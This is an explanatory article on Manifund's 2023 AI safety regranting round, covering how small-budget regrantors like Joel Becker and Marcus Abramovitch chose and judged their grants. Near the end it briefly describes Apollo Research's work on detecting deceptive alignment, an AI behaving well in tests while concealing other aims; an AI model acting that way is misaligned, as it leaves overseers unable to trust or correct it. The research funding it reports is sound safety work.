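# AI safety grants by the small-budget regrantors in Manifund's 2023 regranting round

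## How the 2023 round worked and who held the small budgets

In regranting, a donor gives budgets to chosen individuals, called regrantors, who each decide what to fund. Manifund, a small American nonprofit that grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold, started a regranting programme in the summer of 2023. Most of the money went to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Five regrantors could give up to about $400,000 each. Eleven others, many of whom had little or no record as grantmakers, had about $50,000 each.

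Manifund has run the programme every year since 2023. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had given out $5.1 million in 331 grants, according to Manifund's public dashboard *Where regrantors give*. The 2023 round is unusually easy to study because Manifund publishes who gave, who received, how much and why.

### From donor to payout

As Manifund described the process at launch, a donor gives money to Manifold for Charity, the registered charity behind the site, and divides it among regrantors. Each regrantor can then fund an established charity, a new project or an individual. Manifund expected most grants to start with a conversation between regrantor and recipient, and to take less than two weeks after that conversation.

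The regrantor also posts a write-up, a public note giving the reasons for the grant. A fuller write-up also covers the regrantor's reservations, how they chose the amount, and any conflict of interest. Such conflicts do arise, because the scheme relies on personal networks. Freeman, one of the small-budget regrantors, disclosed in a write-up that the recipient was a housemate and friend.

Regrantors and ordinary donors could also fund projects through the open call, a public listing where anyone could post one. It drew 150 projects in 2023, though Manifund noticed that regrantors generally preferred to fund things they had started themselves.

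Before paying out a grant, Manifund's staff checked that it was legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. Manifund's published rules allowed grants for any cause to charities, individuals and, after some vetting, companies. They prohibited donations to political campaigns, which American law forbids charities to make. Regrantors could fund their own projects, subject to closer scrutiny. Manifund could veto any grant but promised to defer strongly to the regrantor, so an unwise grant would usually be approved if it passed the staff's checks. Once Manifund approved a grant, the money went into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient could withdraw it.

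The regranting model came from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the crypto exchange FTX. The fund gave out about $100 million in six months and considered regranting very promising. Manifold's first investment round began with an offer from a Future Fund regrantor. The fund closed when FTX collapsed in late 2022, and applicants to the remaining funders faced especially long waits. Regranting was appealing because one person could approve a grant without convening a committee.

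### Two tiers

In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor, whom it calls "D". D liked the Future Fund's scheme and wanted to provide $1.5 million for regrantors of their own. The round was to end when the money ran out or after six months. D nominated the five large-budget regrantors and funded their budgets.

Manifund thought five regrantors were too few because it wanted more discussion among regrantors and a wider spread of grants. It therefore chose the small-budget regrantors itself and funded them from its own budget. Most of the money came from a general support grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on humanity's long-term prospects.

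In its review of the year, Manifund counted the grants that regrantors in each tier initiated (set in motion) and supported (gave money to). The large-budget regrantors had a pool of $1.4 million, initiated 5 grants and supported 15. The small-budget regrantors had $400,000, initiated 11 and supported 41. Dividing each pool by the number of grants supported gives about $93,000 per grant in the large tier and just under $10,000 in the small one.

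Eleven budgets of $50,000 would total $550,000, more than the pool. Manifund expected some regrantors to do nothing or withdraw, and says it structured the budgets with that in mind. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was roughly such a case. According to Manifund's transaction record, $50,000 went into his account and was returned. He already recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and wanted the budget for things he could not do there.

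Manifund described its willingness to give budgets to people with no grantmaking record as "hits-based delegating", after hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Because Manifund paid for the small-budget tier itself, it was free to back unconventional candidates. In the comments under the launch post, it said it might actively favour people without much grantmaking experience, since senior grantmakers can usually find money for a good project anyway. A $50,000 budget would let a newcomer build a public record while the stakes were low.

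Manifund's fundraising post *Regranting in 2026* makes the argument more sharply, claiming that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A professional funds the best projects they know of first and works down the list, while a newcomer with different friends and expertise starts at the top of a different list. That seems right, but it assumes the newcomer can tell which projects belong at the top, and under these rules nobody else was going to check.

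### The roster

The names and most of the occupations below come from Manifund's list of people on the site, and other details come from its newsletter and the regrantors' profiles.

| Small-budget regrantor | Occupation or background in 2023 | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus Abramovitch | Ran a crypto fund in order to donate his earnings; former poker player and chemistry PhD student | At launch |
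| Austin Chen | Co-founder of Manifold and founder of Manifund | At launch |
| Isaak Freeman | Mathematics student at Berkeley; former director of Future Forum | At launch |
| Gavriel Kleinwaks | Project manager at 1Day Sooner, working on biosecurity | At launch |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Author of the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* | At launch |
| Ted Suzman | ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities | At launch |
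| Rachel Weinberg | Manifund's engineer and only full-time employee | At launch |
| Renan Araujo | Research manager at Rethink Priorities, a think tank, where he incubated new projects | First week after launch |
| Joel Becker | Background in economics and AI research; the most profitable forecaster on Manifold | First week after launch |
| Ryan Kidd | Co-director of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers | Later in 2023 |
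| Nuño Sempere | Researcher; founder of the forecasting team Samotsvety | Later in 2023 |

Manifund announced 14 regrantors at launch, then opened applications and approved four more (Kidd, Araujo, Becker and Sempere). At the end of the year it counted 16 across both tiers, two fewer than the combined 18, so two members of the launch cohort must have dropped out of the count. This fits Manifund's remark that some regrantors withdrew.

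Suzman and Kidd worked at AI safety organisations, but other small-budget regrantors came from forecasting, biosecurity, finance or a mathematics degree. Several had links to Manifold before they had any to grantmaking. The brief was open, and Sempere wrote on his Manifund profile that he did not yet know what he would do with the money. The possibilities he listed included bounties, bets against applicants, and grants whose appeal other funders could not understand.

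D chose five regrantors of a different sort. Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI, had already spent two years as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, an established funder in the same area. He gave $10,500 for introductory material on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave $100,000 for early work on how neural networks develop during training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, gave $400,000 in two equal parts for computing costs on a set of alignment projects. Tristan Hume of Anthropic gave $150,000 to MATS. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 for a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge that became a standard benchmark.

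### Objections at launch

Manifund announced the round on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, and the comments were mixed.

The harshest exchange was about Chen and Weinberg, who were a couple. An anonymous commenter pointed out that the founder's girlfriend was getting $50,000 to give away, though she was young and had no grantmaking record, and wondered whether "corrupt" was too strong a word. Chen replied that they had married the month before. He said he had consulted the charity's board before hiring Weinberg as a programmer, and that they both held budgets mainly so that they would have to use their own product. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had at first told Chen she didn't want to do it. But she said that making grants had led her to change the questions on the write-up form and fix several small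 faults in the site, and that without her the $50,000 would have sat in a bank account.

Other commenters accepted the reason but not the sum, and asked whether $10,000 would have tested the software just as well. Chen answered that $10,000 pays for a month or two of somebody's salary, which is a single grant. That is a fair reason for a budget larger than one grant, but it doesn't fully justify $50,000. Someone else argued that only the anonymous donor had standing to complain, and Chen said he had told the main donor in advance. But according to Manifund's later account, the small budgets came mostly from its general support grant, so D's consent was not quite the relevant one.

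A second complaint was about geography. The regrantors came overwhelmingly from the San Francisco Bay Area, and because regrantors fund people they know, a cohort from one place will keep finding the same projects. The commenter saw nobody from Africa or Latin America. One regrantor replied that he lived in Latin America and that this had basically no effect on what he funded. His reply corrects the commenter but rather supports the complaint, since what matters is whom a regrantor knows. Weinberg conceded the point and was disappointed that even Britain had so little representation. She attributed this to Manifund's own location and asked for names. Manifund said it chose Araujo, who joined within the week, partly for his contacts across Southeast Asia, India and South America.

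Regrantors were also unpaid. A commenter who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund called grantmaking tough work and wanted Manifund to pay for it as the sums grew. The Future Fund had paid its regrantors, but Chen suspected that its scheme created bad incentives and looked bad. He saw no obviously right way to set pay, whether by the grant, by the hour or by commission, and chose to launch first and return to the question later. Manifund's 2026 list, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, suggests a minimum of five hours of work a month.

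Publishing grant details also raised privacy concerns. One early grant covered medical expenses, and the same former fund manager thought details like that should eventually be visible only to donors. Another commenter observed that publication exposes people with rare names more than people with common ones, because a search for a rare name turns up the grant. Chen thought that ideally almost nothing would be private except dangerous technical information. Applicants who disagreed could go to other funders, which Manifund recommended for sensitive grants. Chen thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that Manifund would change course within a year. Its rules for 2025 still made all grant information public.

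A smaller worry was whether any of the money came from FTX. The FTX Future Fund had earlier given Manifold's charity $500,000 for a separate programme, and about $120,000 of that had been used. Chen said he intended to finance the regrants from other sources. He called the ethical questions thorny and declined to rule out using the remainder for something else.

### A slow start, and Manifund's own verdict

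The former fund manager had also predicted that regrantors might not spend much of their money. Chen called this one of his top concerns. He had issued the first budgets a few weeks before the announcement, and grants were already coming in more slowly than he expected.

A week after launch, regrantors had made six large grants totaling about $70,000. Grantmaking was slow despite interest in the program. 15 people had applied to become regrantors, and one proposal had reached the top of the technology site Hacker News. Manifund guessed that regrantors were busy, write-ups took time, and people were playing "funder chicken", in which each funder holds back in the hope that another will pay. In response, it organized an evening video call for working on write-ups together.

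Funder chicken is hard to fix because waiting can be sensible. A funder may reasonably wonder why nobody has paid for a project yet if it is good. Sempere listed that doubt among the drawbacks of one application that otherwise looked good to him. But when every funder reasons this way, they all treat the lack of funding as evidence against the project, and a good one can go unfunded indefinitely.

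By December, the regrantors with large budgets were having more trouble spending them than those with small budgets. D had picked people with excellent credentials, who tend to be busy, and Manifund concluded that $400,000 was not enough to make them look for grants. Hubinger was the exception, with nine grants. Much of the large pool looked likely to go unspent. Then, in the last weeks of the year, Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave sent in a rush of recommendations that exceeded the budget, and Manifund had to turn down two that it would otherwise have approved.

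In its review, Manifund rated the small-budget tier 8 out of 10 and the large-budget tier 7. It praised the small-budget regrantors for starting good grants and for the care they took with recipients, and called the tier one of its most successful experiments. Manifund had also expected good grants to attract outside donations to the regrantors' budgets, but very little came.

The scores should be given less weight because Chen and Weinberg, who wrote the review, were two of the eleven people in the tier they rated higher. They also admitted that they were badly placed to judge the grants, since they had handed the decisions to people who knew more than they did. D, who, unlike them, had no stake in running the site, judged at a midpoint review in September that the grants were somewhat better than expected. But D was judging the regrants D had funded, which came from the large tier.

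## Joel Becker: small early grants to projects other funders passed over

Becker gave away $51,000 in eight grants, using his $50,000 budget and $1,000 from outside. He cared more about improving the whole funding system for AI and biosecurity work than about how good his own grants would look. So he planned to work quickly, share information with other regrantors and post his evaluations where anyone could criticise them.

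Becker looked for projects that other funders might miss because they were too small or too politically awkward, or because the people behind them were unknown or hadn't realised they could ask for money. He would occasionally make a signal grant, a small payment that shows interest without endorsing the project, in the hope of ending funder chicken, where each funder waits for another to go first. He had no serious expertise in any one field, so he meant to avoid grants that required him to compare technical research agendas. He also planned to leave obviously good ideas to others, giving the example of paying for an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist to change careers.

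| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk (Jordan Schneider) | Newsletter and podcast coverage of China and AI | $17,550 |
| Good Ancestors Policy (Greg Sadler) | Running costs of an Australian policy group | $10,000 |
| ALERT (Nuño Sempere) | A team to respond to global emergencies | $8,000 |
| Robert Long | Research on AI consciousness | $7,200 |
| Holly Elmore | Organising for a moratorium on frontier AI | $2,500 |
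| The Base Rate Times (Marcel van Diemen) | A news site built on prediction markets | $2,500 |
| Zhonghao He | Linking neuroscience to research on the inner workings of AI models | $1,750 |
| Alexa Pan | An explainer on CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre | $1,500 |

Becker later dated this work to the second half of 2022. That must be a mistake, because the programme didn't exist then and the payments on Manifund's *Joel Becker* page begin in 2023.

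### ChinaTalk

Jordan Schneider was running ChinaTalk part-time in 2023, on about $35,000 a year and with 26,000 subscribers. In his Manifund application, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, he requested $150,000 for the core project. The money would let him give up corporate consulting and hire a fellow for a year, at $85,000, to cover AI in China with a focus on safety.

Becker was a long-time listener and worried that he was mistaking his own enjoyment for public value. He found the application unfocused and couldn't tell whether Schneider mainly wanted to influence officials, inform the public, build his own expertise or train young specialists.

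Becker also wondered why nobody else was funding Schneider. The grant would be just as attractive if other grantmakers knew little about China, feared the politics or didn't bother with sums this small. But it wouldn't be worth making if Schneider was less of an expert than he seemed, or if the podcast took very little work. Becker also questioned why Schneider didn't have an important government job if he really advised senior American officials.

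After a call with Schneider, Becker leaned towards the harmless explanations. He learned that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, was very enthusiastic about ChinaTalk but too busy to consider grants of this size. Schneider had left this endorsement out of his application. Becker reasoned that a manipulative applicant would have put it in the first few lines, so Schneider was probably just bad at writing applications for this audience. The omission is evidence only of Schneider's candour, however. Becker still thought the grant looked too good to be true, so he asked two people he trusted. Both were enthusiastic, including a China expert who had once expressed mild doubts about Schneider's technical knowledge.

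Becker offered $10,000, called ChinaTalk perhaps the best opportunity on the site so far, and tried unsuccessfully to persuade other regrantors to bring the total to at least $50,000. Schneider's payment record for 2023 contains five instalments matching Becker's payments, of $10,000, $5,000, $1,000, $650 and $900, and one other donation, of $17. Chen had written that he was happy to defer to Becker's judgement and had considered adding between $5,000 and $10,000, partly to buy advertising, but the record contains no such grant. By the second instalment Becker himself had become "more bearish". He didn't explain why, and he still broadly stood by his reasons for the grant.

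Hubinger, one of the large-budget regrantors, added $20,000 for ChinaTalk in 2024. In 2025, Jesse Richardson picked ChinaTalk as one of three model grants in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund. By then its subscribers had roughly doubled to 51,000, its team had grown to six, and it had covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western observers noticed it in January 2025. ChinaTalk now lists Anthropic and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) among its past funders.

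Becker spotted ChinaTalk's promise early, though it is harder to say how much his money contributed. His $17,550 equalled half of ChinaTalk's annual budget, but Schneider was already reporting annual audience growth of 140% before the grant arrived.

### Robert Long and Eleos AI

Becker knew from the start that he wanted to fund Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that matter morally. The two had shared a house for a couple of months in early 2023, which Becker disclosed as a conflict of interest. During that time, Becker heard Long describe experiments that needed access to the most advanced AI models. Long had contacts at the companies that built them and needed little more than a desk and access. But he had decided not to ask, because he was busy, the request might annoy people, and a similar one had led to nothing a couple of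 months before.

Becker found it preposterous that Long, a leading expert who saw a worrying chance of conscious AI fairly soon, was unsure whether to ask for a desk. Becker thought Long should be asking whether to start a research group as soon as possible.

In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, Long proposed to spend five weeks on a research strategy and experiments. Becker divided Long's existing work into four parts: a paper with the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez, a paper with the philosopher Jeff Sebo, media requests, and looking for jobs and funding. He wanted Long to spend more time on the paper with Perez and much less on media requests and looking for jobs and funding, which together took about 20 hours a week. Over five weeks that came to 100 hours, which Becker rounded up to 120 to allow for expenses and underestimation. At $60 an hour, the total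 was $7,200.

The grant freed up time that Long was spending on interviews and applications. Becker admitted that Long didn't strictly need the money, and that he himself knew far too little about the science to judge it. He was relying on Long to be a sensible expert, in keeping with his plan to invest in people and avoid technical bets.

Other donors filled the rest of the $12,000 target. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch" in an update on Manifund's *Robert Long* page. He reported that he and Perez had finished their paper on using AI systems' self-reports to assess the systems' moral status, and that it had grown into a small research programme that included work on introspection in language models.

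Long later founded the group Becker had urged him to start, Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Five weeks of part-time pay can't have been the main cause. Eleos still had only three staff when Luisa Rodriguez of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him in November 2025.

Becker had been less keen on Long's work with Sebo because it involved no experiments. Long, Sebo and colleagues later published a substantial report, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which argued that some AI systems might realistically be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that AI companies therefore already had responsibilities. Becker was right about Long but may have underrated his work with Sebo.

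### Holly Elmore and the limits on political grants

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, had left a job researching wild animal welfare to build a popular movement to halt frontier AI development. She asked Manifund for $85,000: $50,000 for six months' pay, $10,000 for travel, $10,000 for events and other costs, and a $15,000 buffer.

Elmore (2023) drew her argument from animal advocacy. She argued that groups that negotiate with companies over cage sizes depend on louder groups, such as PETA, to pressure those companies from outside. AI safety had negotiators but almost nobody applying outside pressure. People in the field had told her they were afraid to upset AI companies in case the companies stopped cooperating. An open letter earlier that year calling for a six-month pause had convinced her that the public was receptive.

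The main technical objection to a moratorium was that it might stop developers from using more computing power while algorithms kept improving. When it ended, developers could combine the better algorithms with far more computing power, and AI might advance faster than anyone could respond. Elmore accepted this danger but saw no better option, since she didn't think researchers would make AI safe without more time. Others worried that extreme demands discredit moderate ones, but she replied that extreme demands usually make moderate ones look reasonable.

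The law was a more immediate problem, because American charities cannot donate to political campaigns and may lobby only within limits. On 7 July 2023 Elmore rewrote the proposal to include only activities a charity could fund, but warned that some might still count against Manifund's lobbying allowance. She also started a separate GoFundMe appeal. Manifund was unsure how much of her work it could support.

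Becker gave Elmore $2,500, about 3% of what she had asked for. A grant that small could do little more than signal support. One commenter admired Elmore but expected her mostly to fail, reasoning that most advocacy does. She later founded PauseAI US. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* profile, it organises local groups and lobbies for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. One donor gave $90,000 to one of PauseAI's later appeals. The organisation has lasted, but it is still unclear whether this kind of advocacy works.

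### ALERT, Good Ancestors Policy and the China grants

Sempere, also a small-budget regrantor, wanted to revive ALERT, an idea for a standing emergency team that several people had taken up and dropped. Forecasters would watch for looming catastrophes, and reservists would leave their day jobs to respond. On Manifund's *ALERT := Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team* page, he called it "a bet on variance" because the team would be useful even if the next disaster was very different from the ones people expected.

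Becker offered $5,000 and later added $3,000. He liked that somebody was finally willing to take responsibility for the project, but admitted he had barely considered whether Sempere was the right person. He understood that Open Philanthropy had held back because it wanted an exceptional leader. He felt comfortable ignoring that concern because he thought the people around Open Philanthropy distrusted outsiders too much, though he acknowledged he might be wrong. He disclosed that Sempere was a friend and that his own biosecurity project, Dendritic, overlapped with ALERT.

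His most concrete worry was that the forecasters would raise an alarm and nobody would respond. ALERT became an organisation called Sentinel, and in 2024 Sempere reported that the forecasting was going very well and the response team less so. He was much more confident in the team's ability to detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than in its ability to do anything about one. Sentinel later described the reserve team as something it had planned in the past, and sought $130,000 for an alert system.

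Good Ancestors Policy was at risk of closing when Becker gave it $10,000. Becker's reasons were that Greg Sadler knew Australian policymaking deeply and that leaving such work unfunded would discourage others from trying it. Another regrantor agreed with these reasons in the write-up on Manifund and gave $5,000, the last of their budget. Both had some doubt that Australian policy mattered much to catastrophic risk.

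The group survived. The blogger Scott Alexander's ACX Grants gave Sadler $65,000 in 2024, and that December Open Philanthropy recommended $580,236 over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy* entry. Becker believed that Open Philanthropy had more or less passed on the group earlier, so this looks like a success for his strategy. The later funding is weaker evidence that his grant served as a signal, because ACX Grants said on Manifund that it backed Sadler on the recommendation of a colleague of Sadler's whom it had funded before.

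Becker thought many of his reasons for funding ChinaTalk might also apply to other work on China and AI, and he planned to look for more of it. Becker and Araujo created the Aurora Scholarship for people with ties to China. Another of his China grants funded Pan's explainer. Pan and He, like Long, asked for money only because Becker prompted them.

### His review of himself

Becker expected his large professional network to be his advantage. He had once run a competitive fellowship, thought he was good at choosing people, and planned to ask his contacts whom to fund. Chen, who had taken part in that fellowship, seemed to agree. Afterwards Becker concluded that he had been "pretty wrong". Only the grant to Good Ancestors Policy came from asking his network, and the person who recommended Sadler had already funded him elsewhere.

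He had several guesses about why. Leads seemed to come from talking to people in person, and he had been isolated in 2023. His contacts didn't bring him ideas for new organisations because part of a $50,000 budget couldn't start one. They also weren't in the habit of looking for things to fund.

Becker's conclusion seems a little too harsh. Asking for names didn't work well, but knowing people did matter, at least for Long. Long was a former housemate of Becker's and Sempere was a friend, and together they received $15,200. With the $10,000 for Good Ancestors Policy, about half of Becker's money went to people he knew or to someone a contact had recommended.

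Becker was happier with his decisions. He noted that he was the first donor to nearly all of his projects, that most later raised significant sums from others, and that fellow regrantors endorsed or deferred to his reasoning on four of them. The later funding suggests he could recognise promising projects, but it doesn't show that his grants brought the money in. Deference is even weaker evidence, as the $17 for ChinaTalk illustrates.

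Becker estimated that his process would have taken 59 hours (range 42 to 85), or about seven hours per grant, if he hadn't been enjoying himself. He deliberately spent longer because it was fun and seemed good practice.

The experience also changed how he approached giving his own money. He had to defend his choices to professional peers, and the projects didn't already have social approval. This made his earlier donations seem complacent to him. He planned to stop his recurring gifts and give larger sums less often, even if that meant leaving the Giving What We Can Pledge, a public promise to donate a share of one's income.

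Manifund cites Becker's career as evidence that regranting develops people. In 2025 he joined METR, which tests AI models, and co-wrote some of its most-discussed work. But he already had a research background, so his regranting budget may have had little effect on his career.

### The argument about larger budgets

Becker worried about how well regranting would scale. He expected each regrantor's returns to fall faster than a centralised funder's, because one person hears about a limited number of opportunities. The first few grants would look unusually strong because they used up the best opportunities that person knew about.

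Chen disagreed in the comments. He thought most small-budget regrantors could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year effectively. Starting an organisation often takes more than $50,000, as Becker himself had said, and in many write-ups the regrantor said they would have given more with a larger budget. Manifund could also grow by adding regrantors, and Chen said plenty of people were interested.

Becker said he could happily have given another $150,000 to the projects he had already chosen, and had passed up more than $200,000 of other grants he would have liked to make. With his original budget, that came to over $400,000 in five months. But he thought his returns had dropped sharply after about the first $10,000. He had private information about Long. After the grant to Long, he wrote, a donor was betting on his taste, which seemed less exciting even if the grants were still worth making.

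Becker doubted that other regrantors could find $200,000 to $500,000 of productive grants a year. More than 30% of the money had gone to MATS, Apollo Research and the Long-Term Future Fund, and he didn't think any of them especially needed regranting. A commenter attributed the Long-Term Future Fund's share to Open Philanthropy's matching of donations to it, which pulled money away from other projects. Becker conceded the point. This weakens his statistic, but the explanation doesn't apply to MATS or Apollo.

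Abramovitch, who said he could give away more than $500,000 a year, also objected that small budgets led people to put in $1,000 or $2,000 as a signal and hope that others would follow, when a larger budget would let them fund the whole project. With ChinaTalk, for example, Becker was convinced and wrote the longest case he could, but he still had to fund it in installments, and almost nobody joined him.

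Much of this disagreement is about what a donor should expect. Chen and Abramovitch asked whether regrantors could find more grants worth making, and Becker agreed that he could. He doubted whether those grants would be better than what an ordinary funder would do with the same money.

Manifund later gave Becker a larger budget, putting about $350,000 into his account in 2025 and 2026. He spent it on six projects, at an average of $58,000 each, compared with $6,400 in 2023. The largest recipient, Lyptus Research, got $149,980. When Manifund listed the people it wanted as regrantors for 2026, it singled out Becker's grants to ChinaTalk and to what became Eleos AI. Both came from his original $50,000 budget, though the later grants have had less time to show results.

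## Marcus Abramovitch: larger bets on individual researchers

Abramovitch gave $98,949 in eight grants, nearly twice Becker's total and about a quarter of the money in the small-budget pool. He had a crypto fund called AltX and was one of the top traders on Manifold, but he had no background in AI research.

Abramovitch set out his principles on his Manifund profile. He thought effective altruists exaggerated what could go wrong with a grant and so took too few risks. He also thought people learned more by working directly on a problem than by theorising about it, so he would rather pay for research on detecting deception in AI systems than for training or for organisations that support other researchers. He cared a lot about incentives. Above all, he wanted to back very smart people whose values he trusted, and he considered himself "a very good judge of people". He would fund such people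 if he knew them, even when he couldn't assess their research.

Abramovitch wrote that he would rather fund a group building refuges on islands than someone who wanted to do research on a laptop for a year, but about a third of his money went to two independent researchers, Joseph Bloom and Kunvar Thaman.

| Recipient or project | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | Research on the inner workings of AI models | $25,000 |
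| Rethink Priorities | Testing how the public responds to effective altruist and longtermist messages | $16,650 |
| Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple | Using brain scans to steer language models | $15,000 |
| Developmental interpretability | Early work by the team behind the research group Timaeus | $10,000 |
| Apollo Research | Hiring researchers to test AI models for deception | $9,999 |
| Forecasts of AI governance policies | Estimating what different policies would do | $9,000 |
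| Kunvar Thaman | Research on how concepts interact inside language models | $8,500 |
| Prosaic alignment | New ideas for making AI safe with existing methods | $4,800 |

Abramovitch could give this much because Manifund deposited a second $50,000 for him after he had spent $40,000 of the first on Thiergart and Bloom. Manifund raised Hubinger's budget to encourage him to keep finding grants, and it may have added to Abramovitch's for the same reason. Abramovitch didn't know whether more would follow, so he found the money hard to ration. He put what he thought was his whole remaining balance into the message tests, which explains the odd sum. The remaining $1,051 went back to Manifund.

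Abramovitch thought a project to reduce the suffering of farmed shrimp was extremely cost-effective, but he offered it only $1 because his budget was for work on humanity's long-term future.

### Joseph Bloom

Bloom worked on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. He proposed to study small models that learn to predict an agent's next move from recordings of it moving around a simple grid. He treated these models as a simple stand-in for language models and hoped to learn how a network represents a goal.

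Abramovitch noted that Bloom taught on the ARENA training programme, had done work that Anthropic listed in a research update, and helped maintain TransformerLens, the field's leading software package. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, made Bloom his top choice in the Nonlinear Network, which circulates applications among funders. Nanda also said that many people wanted to hire Bloom.

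For that reason, Abramovitch had one reservation, that Bloom might get better mentorship in a job. Bloom replied that DeepMind had just interviewed him and turned him down. He had a collaborator and planned to look for a mentor, but he also thought some people might do more good by working independently and leaving scarce mentors to others.

Abramovitch thought Bloom should get at least $110,000. He gave $25,000, half his budget at the time. Dylan Mavrides, an individual donor, matched it with the largest independent donation to any Manifund project that year, and smaller gifts brought the total to $51,400. Bloom sent both men monthly updates, and Abramovitch soon rated the grant "10/10" and promised to find more money if Bloom needed it.

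Bloom's own assessment was more modest. He didn't think he had advanced the field much, and he had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be. In a progress report on Manifund, he described several failed attempts to trace computations in the grid models. He and his collaborator Jay Bailey eventually found and altered a model's internal representation of its surroundings. Bloom and another researcher then found where a language model stores the spelling of words. They could delete a letter from a word's representation, but the model would then predict a later letter from the same word. So even after finding a concept inside a model, they couldn't be sure what changing it would do.

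Bloom asked Abramovitch and Mavrides whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that breaks a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features match ideas people recognise, such as words beginning with M. Bloom wrote software for training sparse autoencoders and released a set for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with his code and practical advice.

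This is a good argument for backing a person over a plan, because the research Bloom had proposed went slowly and the more useful work wasn't in his proposal.

Bloom then got six more months of funding from Lightspeed, another funder, and joined MATS with Nanda as his mentor, which resolved Abramovitch's reservation. He also co-authored *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which showed that sparse autoencoders don't reliably split broad concepts into finer ones. This partly answered a question he had raised in his progress report about whether the method systematically misrepresented information. By 2026 he was model transparency lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Manifund wanted him as a regrantor.

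Abramovitch picked well, though Bloom might have found the money elsewhere with Nanda's endorsement. The grant also taught Abramovitch to trust Nanda's advice. When he completed the funding for the $4,800 prosaic alignment project, he cited Nanda's support for it and how well Nanda's advice on Bloom had worked out.

### Kunvar Thaman

Thaman had no comparable list of public endorsements. He also wanted to use sparse autoencoders, but to study how features combine to produce complicated behaviour. *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders* describes how he could switch off a feature in one layer of a model and see which features changed in later layers. He hoped to build an algorithm that used those links to find circuits, the chains of computation behind a particular behaviour.

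Thaman was paying for the work himself and asked for $15,000, mostly for computing. Abramovitch gave $8,500, enough for the computing and a very low salary, and nobody else gave anything. Abramovitch thought the project, if successful, would produce about ten times as much interpretability research per dollar as most of what he saw. But he funded it mainly because he had talked to Thaman many times, knew he was very smart, and doubted that other funders would notice.

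Any advantage regranting has over a committee should appear in cases like this one, where a regrantor knows something about a person that isn't in the application. But these grants are also the hardest for anyone else to check, since someone reading the write-up has only Abramovitch's word for Thaman's ability. Abramovitch acknowledged that independent researchers without mentors had a poor record, and expected the grant to help Thaman get into MATS or a similar program.

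Thaman's project page has no results. Researchers are still interested in the general question. *PolySAE*, a 2026 paper by another group, tries to overcome a limitation of ordinary sparse autoencoders, which can only add concepts together, even though "Starbucks" means more than "star" plus "coffee".

### Lisa Thiergart's brain scans

Thiergart had co-written early work on activation steering, in which researchers change a language model's output by adding a set of numbers to its internal activity. She and David Dalrymple, a researcher who had studied neuroscience at Harvard, proposed to look for a simple mathematical mapping between human brain states and the internal states of language models.

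Manifund's *Activation vector steering with BCI* proposed scanning 25 volunteers for an hour each. If the mapping existed, developers might steer a model towards a particular person's brain states so that it represented that person's opinions better. They might also train the models that score an AI's answers to imitate human brain states while judging, in the hope that those judgements would stay reliable in unfamiliar situations. The budget was $244,000, including $158,000 for salaries and the taxes on them and $16,500 for scanner time.

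Abramovitch interviewed Thiergart and found her smart, articulate and keen to lead projects. He admitted he knew too little about alignment or neurotechnology to judge the idea, and called the grant far more of a bet on the people than on the project. He gave $15,000 so that work could begin while the researchers discussed a cheaper version with the Foresight Institute, another funder.

The project received only one other sizeable gift, also of $15,000. The total of $30,150 was about an eighth of the budget. When Abramovitch asked for news in early 2024, the project hadn't started because it was still short of its minimum funding, and the money was still in Thiergart's account. She expected to decide by the end of March whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return the funds. He appreciated her honesty and was still "bullish" on her.

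The project apparently never went ahead. Manifund listed no refund in its 2025 record of her payments, and the project page has no later update from her or Dalrymple.

The problem was more the kind of project than the choice of person. Bloom's $25,000 paid for several months of work regardless of what other donors gave, whereas Thiergart's $15,000 would achieve nothing unless they supplied most of the rest, and Abramovitch didn't make his gift conditional on that. The idea could be tried more cheaply. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) used existing brain recordings of 12 people listening to stories and needed no new scans.

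### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a new group in London, was looking for ways to detect deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during tests while concealing other aims. It asked for about $600,000 in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*. After agreeing on a combined $300,000, Hume gave $200,000 and Hubinger gave $100,000. Abramovitch then added $9,999.

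Manifund's *Ways to give* lists the total as $339,000 and names the three regrantors, though about $29,000 of that came in other, smaller gifts. Abramovitch's share was 3%.

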